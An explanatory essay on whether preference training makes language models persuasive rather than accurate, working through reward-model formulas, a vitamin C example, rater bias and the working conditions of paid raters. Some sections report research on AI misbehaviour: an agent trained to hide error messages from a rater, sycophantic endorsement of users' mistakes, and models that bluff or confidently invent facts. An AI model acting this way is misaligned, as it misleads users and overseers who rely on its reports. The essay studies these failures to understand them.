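# Does preference training teach language models to persuade rather than to be accurate?

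## How preference training works and where accuracy can be lost

Preference training is a family of methods for adjusting language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, towards answers that people prefer. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, mostly from the web. This makes it good at continuing a passage but poor at answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, gives the example of a model at this stage that completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, then continues with text about internet gambling law.

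Developers fix this with further training, and the best-known part of it is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers pay raters to pick the better of two answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the raters' picks. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well on the reward model. OpenAI announced in 2022 that it had trained ChatGPT this way, and Anthropic, Meta and NVIDIA have used the method since.

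Preference training measures which answers people pick rather than measuring truth directly. A person may pick an answer because it is correct or because it sounds confident. Where raters cannot tell correct answers from those that only sound confident, training on their choices could produce a model that is more convincing than accurate.

### One health question, followed through RLHF

Suppose a user asks whether taking vitamin C will prevent colds, and the model drafts two replies. Answer A: "For most people, no. In trials, people who took it daily caught about as many colds as people who did not, though their colds were slightly shorter." Answer B: "Yes! Vitamin C powers up your immune system. Take 1,000 mg every morning and you should sail through the winter. Great that you're looking after yourself." Answer A is the accurate one, meaning that its claims are true and no stronger than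 the evidence for them.

A rater now sees both answers. Suppose she has no medical training and only a few minutes, and she picks B. The dataset gains one row with the question, B as the chosen answer and A as the rejected one. The row usually doesn't include her reasons. The layout of the screen also matters a little. *Lecture 8*, from the course that accompanies Lambert's textbook, describes an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which Anthropic used for early versions of Claude. A rater who saw no difference in substance still had to favor one answer, and tone or length could easily decide which.

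The wording of the task matters more. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points out that developers rarely spell out what a rater's judgment is for. The rater might be extending the developers' own views to cases they have no time to look at, giving evidence about a fact, or exercising some authority over how the system should behave, as one member of a representative public. For the vitamin C question, developers need evidence about a fact, which takes knowledge or expertise, but a rater told to "pick the answer you prefer" isn't asked for either. So accuracy can be lost at this step even when nobody is careless and the rater does what she was asked.

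Next comes the reward model. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra component that outputs a single number, r, for any question and answer. The standard way to fit it, the Bradley-Terry model, treats the gap between two scores as a prediction about the rater:

P(rater picks B over A) = σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If both answers score 0.5, the predicted chance that the rater picks B is 50%. If B scores 1.5 and A scores 0.5, it is 73%. Training lowers −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which falls from 0.69 to 0.31 as the gap grows from 0 to 1, if the rater chose B. The formula depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing, and it has no term for whether vitamin C works.

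A single row has little effect on the reward model, but over tens of thousands of rows the model learns what the chosen answers tend to have in common and applies it to questions no rater ever saw. If raters often chose the more assured answer, the model will also give assurance a higher score on a question about back pain. According to Lambert, that single score combines helpfulness and honesty with tone, format, length, and the psychology of the person who did the rating.

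In the last step the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers maximise

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence term measures how far the model has drifted from the starting model. It grows when the new model gives high probability to text that the starting model would rarely have produced, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is there because, without it, a heavily trained model will find strange text that the reward model overrates. It does a decent job of keeping out gibberish. But it doesn't measure accuracy, so if the starting model occasionally produced something like answer B, training can make B common with only a modest penalty. How common depends on how hard developers train and on how the reward model's errors correlate with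 its scores.

The reward also usually applies to the whole answer, so a false sentence in a well-organised, friendly reply gets the same reward as the sentences around it.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, omits the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It trains the language model directly on the pairs, making chosen answers more probable relative to rejected ones. Training still targets the raters' choices, so the model can learn any preference they have for answers like B.

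### What is correct, what raters approve and what training optimises

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives symbols to the three verdicts in the vitamin C story. R* is what developers want, which here is correctness. Measuring it typically takes experts with no time limit, which is too expensive at scale. R-human is the verdict of one person working under a time limit. R-train is the score that training optimises, normally a low-cost automatic imitation of R-human. Answer A does better on R*, while answer B does better on R-human and, once the reward model has learned from enough raters like ours, on R-train as well.

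Wen and colleagues measured these gaps for one task, judging whether short computer programs were correct. Their evaluators mostly checked a program by writing two or three easy tests, so the researchers built R-train from the two easiest tests available. That score correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as one person's verdict correlated with another's (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with people's verdicts at 0.49, so passing easy tests predicted human approval somewhat better than correctness did. The evaluators were ten students and the difference is not huge, but it gives a sense of how the gap can look before a model learns to exploit it.

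With the scores separated, the question of whether preference training teaches persuasion over accuracy breaks into three claims, and researchers can test each without the others:

1. Raters prefer persuasive text to accurate text when the two conflict. Testing this needs people and pairs of answers, and no training at all.
2. The reward model learns that preference. Here one can take a false answer, make it sound surer without changing its content, and see whether the score goes up.
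3. Optimisation amplifies it. This takes a comparison of the same language model before and after training, on accuracy and on human approval both.

Preference training passes on raters' taste for persuasion only if raters favour persuasive answers, the reward model learns that bias, and training then makes the language model act on it. Each step can fail on its own. Raters might lean slightly towards confident answers while the reward model treats the lean as noise. A reward model might learn the bias while a short training run with a heavy KL penalty leaves it mostly unused. Reward models also acquire quirks that no rater had, such as Lambert's example of rare words that happen to raise the score. A language model that exploits such a quirk has a defect, but one that didn't come from people's taste for persuasion.

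### Persuasive is not the same as confident or likeable

Studies in this area often measure one property of text and discuss another. Five of them are worth keeping apart.

| Text is… | In the vitamin C case | How one would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| persuasive | the reader comes away more inclined to believe that vitamin C prevents colds | belief before and after reading |
| engaging | the reader enjoys the reply and keeps going | likes, reading time, return visits |
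| confident | the reply has "will" where it could have "may" | counts of hedges, or readers' ratings of certainty |
| clear | the reader can restate the advice correctly | comprehension questions |
| sycophantic | the reply endorses vitamin C because the user swears by it | the same question with and without the user's opinion |

These properties overlap, and answer B has most of them. But a reply can be confident without being engaging, or engaging without changing anyone's mind. Accurate text can also have nearly all of these properties. "No, it won't stop you catching colds" is both accurate and confident. A preference for clear answers is mostly a good thing, and Lambert argues that critics underrate style because the way an answer presents information affects how well people take it in. So a finding that raters like longer or more assertive answers doesn't show that anyone came to believe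 something false. That has to be measured separately, and many studies don't do so.

Lodoen and Orchard (2025) use "persuasion" more broadly still. In *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they argue that RLHF builds persuasion into chatbots, because fluent text with no visible author makes certain ways of writing and looking things up seem natural. Their paper is a rhetorical analysis without an experiment. It describes a slow influence on habits, which could occur even if a chatbot never stated a falsehood.

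### Paid raters and users

Preferences come from users as well as paid raters. Users can click a thumbs-up or choose between two replies on the screen. Lambert shows ChatGPT asking users to make such a choice, as do Lodoen and Orchard, who presume that the clicks are used to train a later reward model. Developers can also use unprompted behavior, such as closing the tab or asking for another answer.

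User feedback and paid ratings probably push a model in different directions. Paid raters follow instructions. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method ChatGPT followed, OpenAI wrote pages of instructions on ranking answers as helpful, truthful and harmless. Users have no instructions and usually have a stake in the answer. The person asking about vitamin C may already have bought the tablets, and answer B compliments the person who is voting, whereas a paid rater would be reading a compliment to someone else. User feedback therefore seems likely to reward flattery and enjoyment more directly, while paid ratings seem likely to reward whatever looks good under the instructions in the time available, which in turn depends on how employers recruit and pay raters.

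Users' one advantage is that they know whether the answer fitted their situation and sometimes find out whether the advice worked. A click made ten seconds after reading captures very little of this.

Lambert says it is an open question whether preferences collected from people at work carry over to the people who use the product. Until someone answers it, an experiment with paid raters is weak evidence about training on users' clicks, and vice versa. Wen and colleagues, unusually, tried both sources on one task. They trained one reward model on recruited evaluators' judgments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers to their own prompts.

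### The mix of rewards in 2025 and 2026

InstructGPT's developers first trained the model on roughly 10,000 worked examples, then fitted a reward model to comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and finally ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. Human preference was the only source of reward. Much of the research on RLHF and accuracy assumes this kind of training.

Current recipes combine preference training with other methods. After preference training, the Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3, an open model released in late 2024, using reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, for example against the known solution to a maths problem. The Chinese company DeepSeek did most of the reinforcement learning for R1, its 2025 reasoning model, on checkable problems and added preference-based reward models near the end for general questions. By 2026 several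 developers were training separate specialist models and merging their skills into one model. The developers of the leading closed models have not published their full recipes, so outsiders can't tell what share of the reward used to train ChatGPT or Claude comes from human preference.

Developers still use human preference data. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) says that the company engages crowd workers for tasks including "preference selection", and that it aims its later training at the values in a written constitution. Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though AI graders, language models that compare answers in place of people, are far cheaper. His rule of thumb is that human ratings are noisy but have little bias, while AI ratings are consistent but heavily biased. An AI grader doesn't get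 tired, but it may well favour answers that resemble its own, and do so consistently.

A newer kind of reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria for one prompt that an AI grader applies item by item. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists rubrics, human feedback and verifiable rewards as the kinds of reward now in use, and notes that rubrics make training depend heavily on the quality of the grader. Developers also combine these rewards. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) adds together a rubric score, a global score and checks in code. Its rationale is that preference-based reward models apply to almost anything but are opaque, whereas verifiable rewards are reliable but need an outcome that a machine can check.

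A rubric can address the vitamin C problem by including an item such as "states that daily vitamin C does not prevent colds in most people", but some rubrics barely mention accuracy. Lambert reproduces instructions for science questions that require the rubric's writer to work from a reference answer and mark critical facts as essential. He also prints a rubric for a request to suggest five mysterious artefacts for a museum exhibition. Its ten criteria require intrigue and engaging language. Only one mentions accuracy, along with organisation and coherence, and none requires the artefacts to exist.

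Preferences can also re-enter training through the rubric. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains both the model that writes rubrics and the model that applies them to predict which of two answers a preference dataset marks as better. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) does something similar for long research reports, rewarding a rubric when it ranks the report that people preferred above the one they rejected. If assured prose misled those people into preferring a report, a rubric that gives points for assured prose would earn reward.

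Older findings about RLHF apply to today's models better for some tasks than for others. They probably overstate the problem for mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. Programs can seldom check health advice or a summary of climate research, so the reward still comes from human preferences, AI graders or rubrics. An experiment from 2024 can show what a preference-based reward does in such cases, but not how much of the effect remains when that reward is one signal among several. Overconfidence persists in newer models. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was more accurate overall than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but slightly more prone to inventing facts, with "a surprising number of cases" in which it confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Those results do not identify which stage of training is responsible.

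## When a bias in ratings becomes a habit of the model

If raters favour persuasive answers and the reward model learns that preference exactly, two formulas determine how strongly a model trained with an idealised version of RLHF will share the preference and how its accuracy will change. Accuracy can fall even though raters reward it, or rise despite their strong preference for persuasive answers.

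### From votes to probabilities

The Bradley-Terry model predicts votes from rewards, but it also works in reverse. If P is the share of raters who pick B over A, then

r(B) − r(A) = log(P / (1 − P))

The fraction P / (1 − P) is the odds on B. If 69% of raters pick B, the odds are about 2.2 to 1, and a reward model that fits the votes gives B a reward 0.8 higher than A's.

For any one question, the solution that maximises the training objective (average reward minus the drift penalty) is

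new(y) = old(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Here y is an answer the model could give, old(y) is its probability before training, new(y) is its probability afterwards, and r(y) is its reward. A smaller β weakens the penalty and allows more change. Z is the sum of old(y) × exp(r(y) / β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

We can show that this is the optimum by writing q(y) for the right-hand side, which gives r(y) = β log(q(y) / old(y)) + β log Z. The objective for any model π is then β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ q). Only the second term depends on π, and it reaches its maximum of zero when π equals q.

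Together, the two formulas imply that training multiplies the odds of B against A by (P / (1 − P)) raised to the power 1/β. If raters prefer B 69% of the time and β is 1, B becomes about 2.2 times as likely relative to A as it was before. The factor rises to about 5 when β is 0.5, and to nearly 3,000 when β is 0.1. So a moderate preference among raters can become something the model does almost every time.

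### Four kinds of answer

Suppose a model can give four kinds of answer to a health question, each either accurate or inaccurate and either persuasive or plain. In this invented example, raters give persuasive style a reward of 0.8 and accuracy a reward of 0.2, the two rewards add, and β is 0.5.

| Kind of answer | Share before | Reward | exp(reward / 0.5) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accurate, plain | 50% | 0.2 | 1.49 | 26% |
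| accurate, persuasive | 10% | 1.0 | 7.39 | 26% |
| inaccurate, plain | 15% | 0 | 1.00 | 5% |
| inaccurate, persuasive | 25% | 0.8 | 4.95 | 43% |

Multiplying each starting share by its factor gives 0.746, 0.739, 0.150 and 1.238, which sum to 2.873. Dividing each product by this sum, Z, gives the last column. Accurate answers fall from 60% of the total before training to about 52% after it.

When two answers have the same style, raters in this example slightly prefer the accurate one, picking it 55% of the time. But training also makes persuasive answers more likely, and only 29% of the starting model's persuasive answers are accurate, compared with 77% of its plain ones.

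If raters can check facts, so that accuracy earns 1.0 instead of 0.2, and nothing else changes, accuracy rises to about 84%. If accuracy still earns 0.2 but style is unrelated to accuracy in the starting model, with 35% of both accurate and inaccurate answers being persuasive, style boosts both groups equally and accuracy rises to about 69%.

| Reward for accuracy | Persuasive answers start out less accurate | Style unrelated to accuracy |
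|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 52% | 69% |
| 1.0 | 84% | 92% |

Raters' preference for style is the same in all six cells, so the differences in outcome depend on how well raters can check answers and on whether persuasive answers start out less accurate.

The break-even reward for accuracy in the left-hand column is about 0.37. At that reward, the accurate answer wins 59% of comparisons between answers in the same style. This would happen if 18% of raters knew the facts and always picked the accurate answer, while everyone else guessed. A reward of 0.2 corresponds to 10% of raters knowing the facts, and a reward of 1.0 to 46%. Anything that helps raters check the facts, such as having two models debate in front of them, affects the share who know them.

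As training pressure increases, accuracy can fall and then recover. In the original case, lowering β to 0.3 reduces accuracy a little further, to 50%, but lowering it to 0.1 brings accuracy back up to 75%. The highest-scoring answers are both accurate and persuasive, and with enough pressure the model gives little else. This recovery depends on the reward model fully preserving raters' slight preference for accuracy. If the reward model gives no credit for accuracy, more pressure only lowers accuracy towards 29%, the share of persuasive answers that were accurate before training.

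### The covariance condition

The general version of this argument comes from Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Take any property g that an answer can have, scored from 0 to 1. They prove that training at the optimum changes the average of g by

Cov(g, exp(r / β)) / Z

where the covariance is over answers that the starting model would give to the question. Covariance is positive if answers with the property tend to get larger multipliers, and negative if they tend to get smaller ones. Shapira and colleagues use it for sycophancy, with g marking answers that endorse a user's false belief, but the formula holds for accuracy too. In the table of four answers, the covariance between accuracy and the multiplier is −0.239, and dividing by 2.873 gives the drop of eight percentage points.

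When training is gentle (β is large), it is enough to compare average rewards. Accuracy falls if accurate answers have a lower average reward than inaccurate ones. In the example the averages are 0.33 and 0.50, so accuracy falls. Under stronger training this comparison can give the wrong answer, because the exponential gives much more weight to the highest rewards. A few sycophantic answers with very high rewards can make sycophancy grow even where corrections have a higher average reward.

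The size of the change also depends on how often the starting model's answers already have the property. If the model gives the false answer to a question one time in a thousand, a fivefold multiplier raises that to about five in a thousand. Training therefore does little damage on questions the starting model reliably answers correctly, and the damage should be concentrated on questions it answers inconsistently.

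Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap back to votes as well. They look at pairs in which one answer agrees with the user's mistake and the other corrects it, and average the log-odds of raters choosing the agreeing answer. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the votes, this average equals the gap in mean reward. The average can be negative even when the agreeing answer wins most pairs. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth because the error there is obvious. The first nine pairs contribute 0.2 each and the tenth contributes −2.9, so the average is negative and gentle training reduces sycophancy. Raters who miss most errors can therefore still push a model towards the truth if they strongly reject the errors they catch.

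### Why more raters don't cancel a shared bias

Large preference datasets pool the judgments of many people, and one might hope that individual weaknesses average out. Some do. Write the score gap that rater i perceives between two answers as

gap(i) = t + b + e(i)

where t is the gap that developers want to measure, b is a bias that raters have in common, and e(i) is that rater's own error, independent of everyone else's and zero on average. Averaging over n raters leaves t + b plus an error whose typical size shrinks with the square root of n. With a thousand raters, only about 3% of the individual error is left. The whole of b is still there.

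Raters can share the bias even if they work alone in different countries, as long as assured prose sways most of them in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, distinguish this shared bias from correlation between raters, which people easily confuse with it. Correlation makes a dataset less informative than its size suggests. In their illustration, the votes of a thousand raters in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, carry about as much information as 48 independent votes. But correlation doesn't change the average shift, which would remain even if the raters were independent.

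Their paper hypothesizes that stress and workload could be sources of shared bias, but it has no direct evidence from preference raters. The arithmetic is the same for any source of bias. Suppose a bias raises the share of votes for some kind of answer from 50% to 53%, a shift nobody would notice by looking at individual votes. The reward gap then grows by 0.12, and with β at 0.5, the odds of that kind of answer rise by 27%.

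Raters' votes aren't enough to measure their average bias. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, model each rater as adding a personal bonus to answers with some attribute. They prove that you can work out from votes how raters' bonuses differ, provided enough raters have judged the same comparisons, but not what the average bonus is. If the attribute is persuasiveness, taking 0.8 off every rater's bonus and adding 0.8 to the true value of persuasive answers leaves the predicted probability of every vote unchanged. So even with unlimited preference data, you can't tell whether persuasive answers are better or raters merely like them. Someone has to bring in outside information, such as a fact-check, or decide what should count.

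Ferrara and colleagues also tested how DPO affects a bias they had planted. They took an existing set of answers, ended each with a signature containing a first name coded for gender and race, and simulated sixty raters who on average favoured certain names. Before training, the model signed with favoured and unfavoured names about equally often. Afterwards, it signed with a favoured name with probability 0.96. Because the names had nothing to do with the quality of the answers, the result clearly shows DPO amplifying a bias. It isn't evidence about persuasion, since the researchers chose how biased their raters were.

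Independent errors also weaken the reward for accuracy, because a rater who guesses between an accurate and an inaccurate answer pulls the vote towards 50%. If the same rater still reacts to tone, the reward for style doesn't shrink with it. Ignorance about facts then gives style a larger share of the reward, even though it favours neither answer.

### Overoptimisation

Everything so far assumed a reward model that reproduces raters' preferences perfectly, but real ones make errors. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when training exploits those errors too much. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of people. They fitted smaller reward models to its labels on 100,000 comparisons, then optimised language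 models against those reward models, in some runs with reinforcement learning and in others by sampling many answers and keeping the one with the highest score.

The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed d × (a − c log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and c are constants fitted to the data. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. A KL penalty had roughly the same effect as stopping early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings.

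*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the finding to methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model to exploit. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell, and the same formula fitted the curve.

Random error in the reward doesn't easily explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the smaller model's score were the gold score plus independent noise (normal or bounded, with normally distributed gold scores), raising the smaller model's score would always raise the gold score too, though by less. A decline therefore implies errors more harmful than this kind of noise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found a similar tolerance for noise with newer models. When they randomised labels, changing about a third of 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gold score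 still grew with data in much the same way. It grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a quantity that rises by only about 40% between 600 comparisons and 300,000. The safe amount of drift accordingly grows with the logarithm of the amount of data.

Overoptimisation and the bias in the worked example are separate problems, though discussions of RLHF often confuse them. The gold model in these experiments represents what raters like. When its score falls, training has produced text that raters would reject, and more or better preference data helps. In the worked example, the reward model makes no mistakes about what raters like, and raters approve more of the answers after training, but accuracy still falls. More data of the same kind would only make that result more certain. The two problems can also occur together. For instance, raters may mildly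 prefer confident prose, and the reward model may overestimate that preference when it scores answers more confident than any the raters saw.

### Raters who see only part of the evidence

Raters may prefer persuasive text as a matter of taste, as discussed so far, but they may also be making a sensible guess when they can't see enough. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a rater who reasons well but sees only part of what happened. She forms a belief about the rest and votes for whatever has the higher expected value under that belief. With unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF then finds the behaviour that looks best to her.

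Lang and colleagues' main example is an AI agent that installs software while a rater reads the log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention a package, the rater has to guess whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the failure. If she thinks hiding is unlikely, a hidden failure scores better than a visible one, and training teaches the agent to hide errors. When they simulated this, the agent's behaviour switched between hiding and showing errors at exactly the level of suspicion that their equations predicted.

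"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves a general result for cases where the same events always look the same to the rater. If a policy is optimal under RLHF but not in truth, it must show at least one of two faults when compared with a policy that is optimal in truth but not under RLHF. In "deceptive inflation", the rater overestimates the policy more than she would the truly optimal one, and it looks better to her as a result. In "overjustification", she underestimates the policy less than she would the truly optimal one, but it performs worse in truth because it spends effort on looking good. The paper illustrates this with a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how hard she worked and leaves no time to plan.

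A rater judging health advice is in a similar position. She sees the reply but not the trials behind it, so when she can't check a claim, the reward reflects what she assumes about it. Deceptive inflation here would be unsupported certainty, and overjustification would perhaps be a long display of reasoning and references that the reader didn't need. This is an analogy, since the formal examples involve agents running commands.

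In this model, the rater errs because she makes wrong assumptions about how the AI system behaves. Lang and colleagues note that if she knew exactly how it behaved, her judgments would be right on average, however little she saw. In the worked example, a rater who couldn't check any facts but knew that 29% of persuasive answers and 77% of plain ones were accurate would treat a persuasive tone as a warning. Raters who take confidence as a sign of knowledge may well be right about colleagues and doctors, but with this system they trust the less accurate kind of answer more.

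The same problem can arise without human preferences. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examines a reward computed by a program, for models that judge whether code is correct. A test can confirm a model's claim that the code has a bug if the model gives an input on which the code fails, but tests can only refute a claim that the code is correct, never confirm it. The model is therefore rewarded for answering "correct" whenever the tests miss a bug, even if it is bluffing.

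### How often the conditions hold

The formulas specify the conditions under which accuracy falls, but the theoretical papers contain only a little evidence on how often real training meets them.

The most direct measurement comes from Shapira and colleagues, who added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, either as a tentative suggestion or as a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the endorsing answers had the higher average score. They then sampled several answers per prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Sampling more answers made sycophancy more common on the prompts where endorsing answers had the higher average score and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

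By that measure, correction is rewarded on most prompts. The figure also comes from answers written under instructions to agree or disagree, and a model might answer differently without those instructions. It covers only agreement with users, which is one way of being persuasive. However, a model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic across the full set of prompts than its counterpart trained without it.

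A small change to the reward can also make a model more confident and less accurate. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against a public reward model. Without further adjustments, the model's accuracy and expressed confidence did not change. When they added a penalty for length, its answers became shorter but more confident, and its accuracy fell on open-ended trivia questions while holding steady on multiple-choice ones. Both runs used the same starting model and reward model, so neither a preference for confident answers in the reward model nor the unchanged confidence in the first run would have predicted the second result.

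Outsiders can't fill in the table of four answers for commercial systems because they don't know how accurate a model's persuasive answers are before preference training, or how strongly the reward favours accuracy when style is held constant. The second number depends on what raters know, how much time they have and what their employers pay them to look for.

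## Who the raters are and what their jobs reward

Raters' knowledge, time and instructions depend largely on the firms that hire them. Developers often buy ratings from contractors, and developer and contractor together decide whom to recruit, how to pay them and how long a task may take. These terms could weaken the reward for accuracy even if raters had no preference for persuasive prose, because checking a claim takes much longer than picking the answer that sounds right.

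### From crowd workers to hired professionals

Early RLHF projects relied on contractors and on crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. Lodoen and Orchard report that Filipino and Bangladeshi nationals made up half of OpenAI's raters. Anthropic chose people who wrote well, expecting them to judge answers well too. Good writers may be good judges of clarity, but spotting a false claim about a drug takes a different skill.

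Google has used thousands of raters in the United States through GlobalLogic, a contractor owned by Hitachi. Someone who works with these raters estimated that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors (The Nation, 2025). GlobalLogic's recruits included Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer from Texas. A recruiter messaged her in 2024 about a vaguely titled writing job, according to a Guardian investigation excerpted in Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). GlobalLogic also had "super raters", including writers and teachers, who reviewed and rewrote the answers of Google's Gemini chatbot and the AI summaries in Google's search results (Outlook Business, *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*).

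Newer firms specialise in recruiting professionals. Mercor, founded in 2023, hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* lists astronomers, psychologists, comedians and investment bankers among the people Mercor looks for. According to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's retelling of a report by The Verge and New York Magazine, people in the industry worried that chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much practical work. Developers therefore began paying professionals to write rubrics. This is a journalist's account of opinion in the industry and includes no measurements.

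Pay varies widely. GlobalLogic's raters earned $16 to $21 an hour, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, which summarises the Guardian investigation. Super raters started at $28 to $32, but the company later brought in new ones through third parties at $18 to $22. Mercor has offered poets up to $150 an hour and a dermatologist up to $250. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys by October 2026.

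High pay is a poor guide to a rater's expertise. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a comparison of advertised rates by the job board AITraining.jobs, covers roles open to US residents on 4 December 2026. In law, medicine and finance, the best-paying platform offered $300 an hour and the worst-paying offered $24. The categories are broad and the jobs may differ, but even in the typical category, the best-paying platform advertised more than four times the rate of the worst-paying one.

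### Time limits and the cost of checking a fact

One GlobalLogic rater described pressure to work faster while she handled answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. She told the Guardian that she pictured someone sitting in a car after a diagnosis, searching for the text she was editing. Raters working on Bard, Gemini's predecessor, made similar complaints to Bloomberg in 2023. OSNews quotes Bloomberg's findings that people without specific expertise judged answers about medication doses and state laws, and that some deadlines were as short as three minutes. Some of these raters earned as little as $14 an hour, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

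Professional raters report time pressure too. bianet's *Humans in the machine* follows a freelance communications expert, whom it calls Victoria, who took a contract to work on a leading laboratory's model. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task. Raters got no pay for tasks that ran over the limit, and the number of people on the project tripled.

Suppose a firm pays $4 for each comparison. A rater who reads the two vitamin C answers and picks one in six minutes earns $40 an hour. If she spends another six minutes looking up the trials, she earns $20 an hour. If the firm doesn't pay for comparisons that take more than ten minutes, she earns nothing for the ones she checks. Hourly pay removes the direct penalty for checking, but a target number of tasks per hour restores it.

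Time limits on raters could make the trained model much less accurate. In the worked example with four kinds of answer, if time limits cut the share of raters who know the facts from 46% to 10%, the model's accuracy would fall from 84% to 52%.

Monitoring doesn't necessarily make raters more accurate. Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, which the company says ensures that they work during paid hours and don't use AI to critique the AI. Such software can show that a rater is busy, but a rater who reads steadily for two minutes and then picks the wrong answer still looks diligent.

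The work is also insecure. 凤凰网's article describes Katya, a former journalist and content marketer whose first Mercor project stopped two days after she joined and was then cancelled. When a second offer came on a Sunday evening, she accepted it and worked until she had to sleep. A Business Insider extract published by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes people Uber recruited for AI training work. One received a termination email that gave no reason, and another never got any hours on a job advertised at $150 an hour. Raters who can lose their work without explanation have a reason to choose the answer a reviewer is least likely to question, which favours accurate answers if the reviewer checks facts but polished ones if the reviewer skims.

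All of this evidence is testimony, mostly from a few people. The Guardian spoke to ten current and former GlobalLogic employees, according to a Slashdot post by mspohr, *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*. None of these reports compares the votes of hurried and unhurried raters. Google also disputes that its raters train its models. A spokesperson told the Guardian that the ratings help measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, these raters affect the models only indirectly, for instance when engineers use the ratings to decide which version of a model is better.

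### Scoring raters by agreement

Developers can't check every vote against a known answer, so they often measure how well a rater's votes agree with those of other raters or of the developer's own staff. These two comparisons reward different behaviour.

Suppose a rater knows that the modest vitamin C answer is accurate, but expects 69% of her colleagues to pick the confident one. She can expect to match a randomly chosen colleague 69% of the time if she picks the confident answer, but only 31% of the time if she picks the accurate one. When her pay or her place on the project depends on matching, the confident answer serves her better, even if she is sure of the facts and doesn't like confident prose herself. If the other raters reason the same way, agreement rises and the data looks better. The same incentive helps accuracy on questions where most raters can spot the error, and it has no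 effect on raters who don't know how the firm scores them.

OpenAI used the other comparison for InstructGPT in 2022. According to Coyne, OpenAI could reject applicants who agreed with its researchers on fewer than 75% of test items, though rejection wasn't automatic. (Lodoen and Orchard instead describe a 76% agreement rate among the raters themselves.) OpenAI acknowledged that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". This kind of selection favours raters who share the researchers' knowledge and any care they take over facts, but also their taste, including any preference for a certain tone.

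Anthropic did nearly the opposite in the same year. It didn't filter raters by agreement and removed only a few whose work was very poor. It also didn't define helpfulness and harmlessness for them, but let "crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit".

These policies make sense for different jobs, and Coyne's three models of the rater's role explain which policy suits which job. Applied to the vitamin C question, they look like this:

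| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | If raters disagree with the developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| extension | people who judge as the developers would | Which answer fits our guidelines better? | the developers overrule them |
| evidence | people with medical knowledge | Given what you know, which answer is true? | the developers have reason to think again |
| authority | a random, representative sample of the public | Which answer should the system give? | the raters' decision counts |

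Coyne also allows for evidence about what the public believes or prefers, which requires a representative sample rather than experts. Such a poll can accurately measure public opinion even if respondents favour a false answer about vitamin C.

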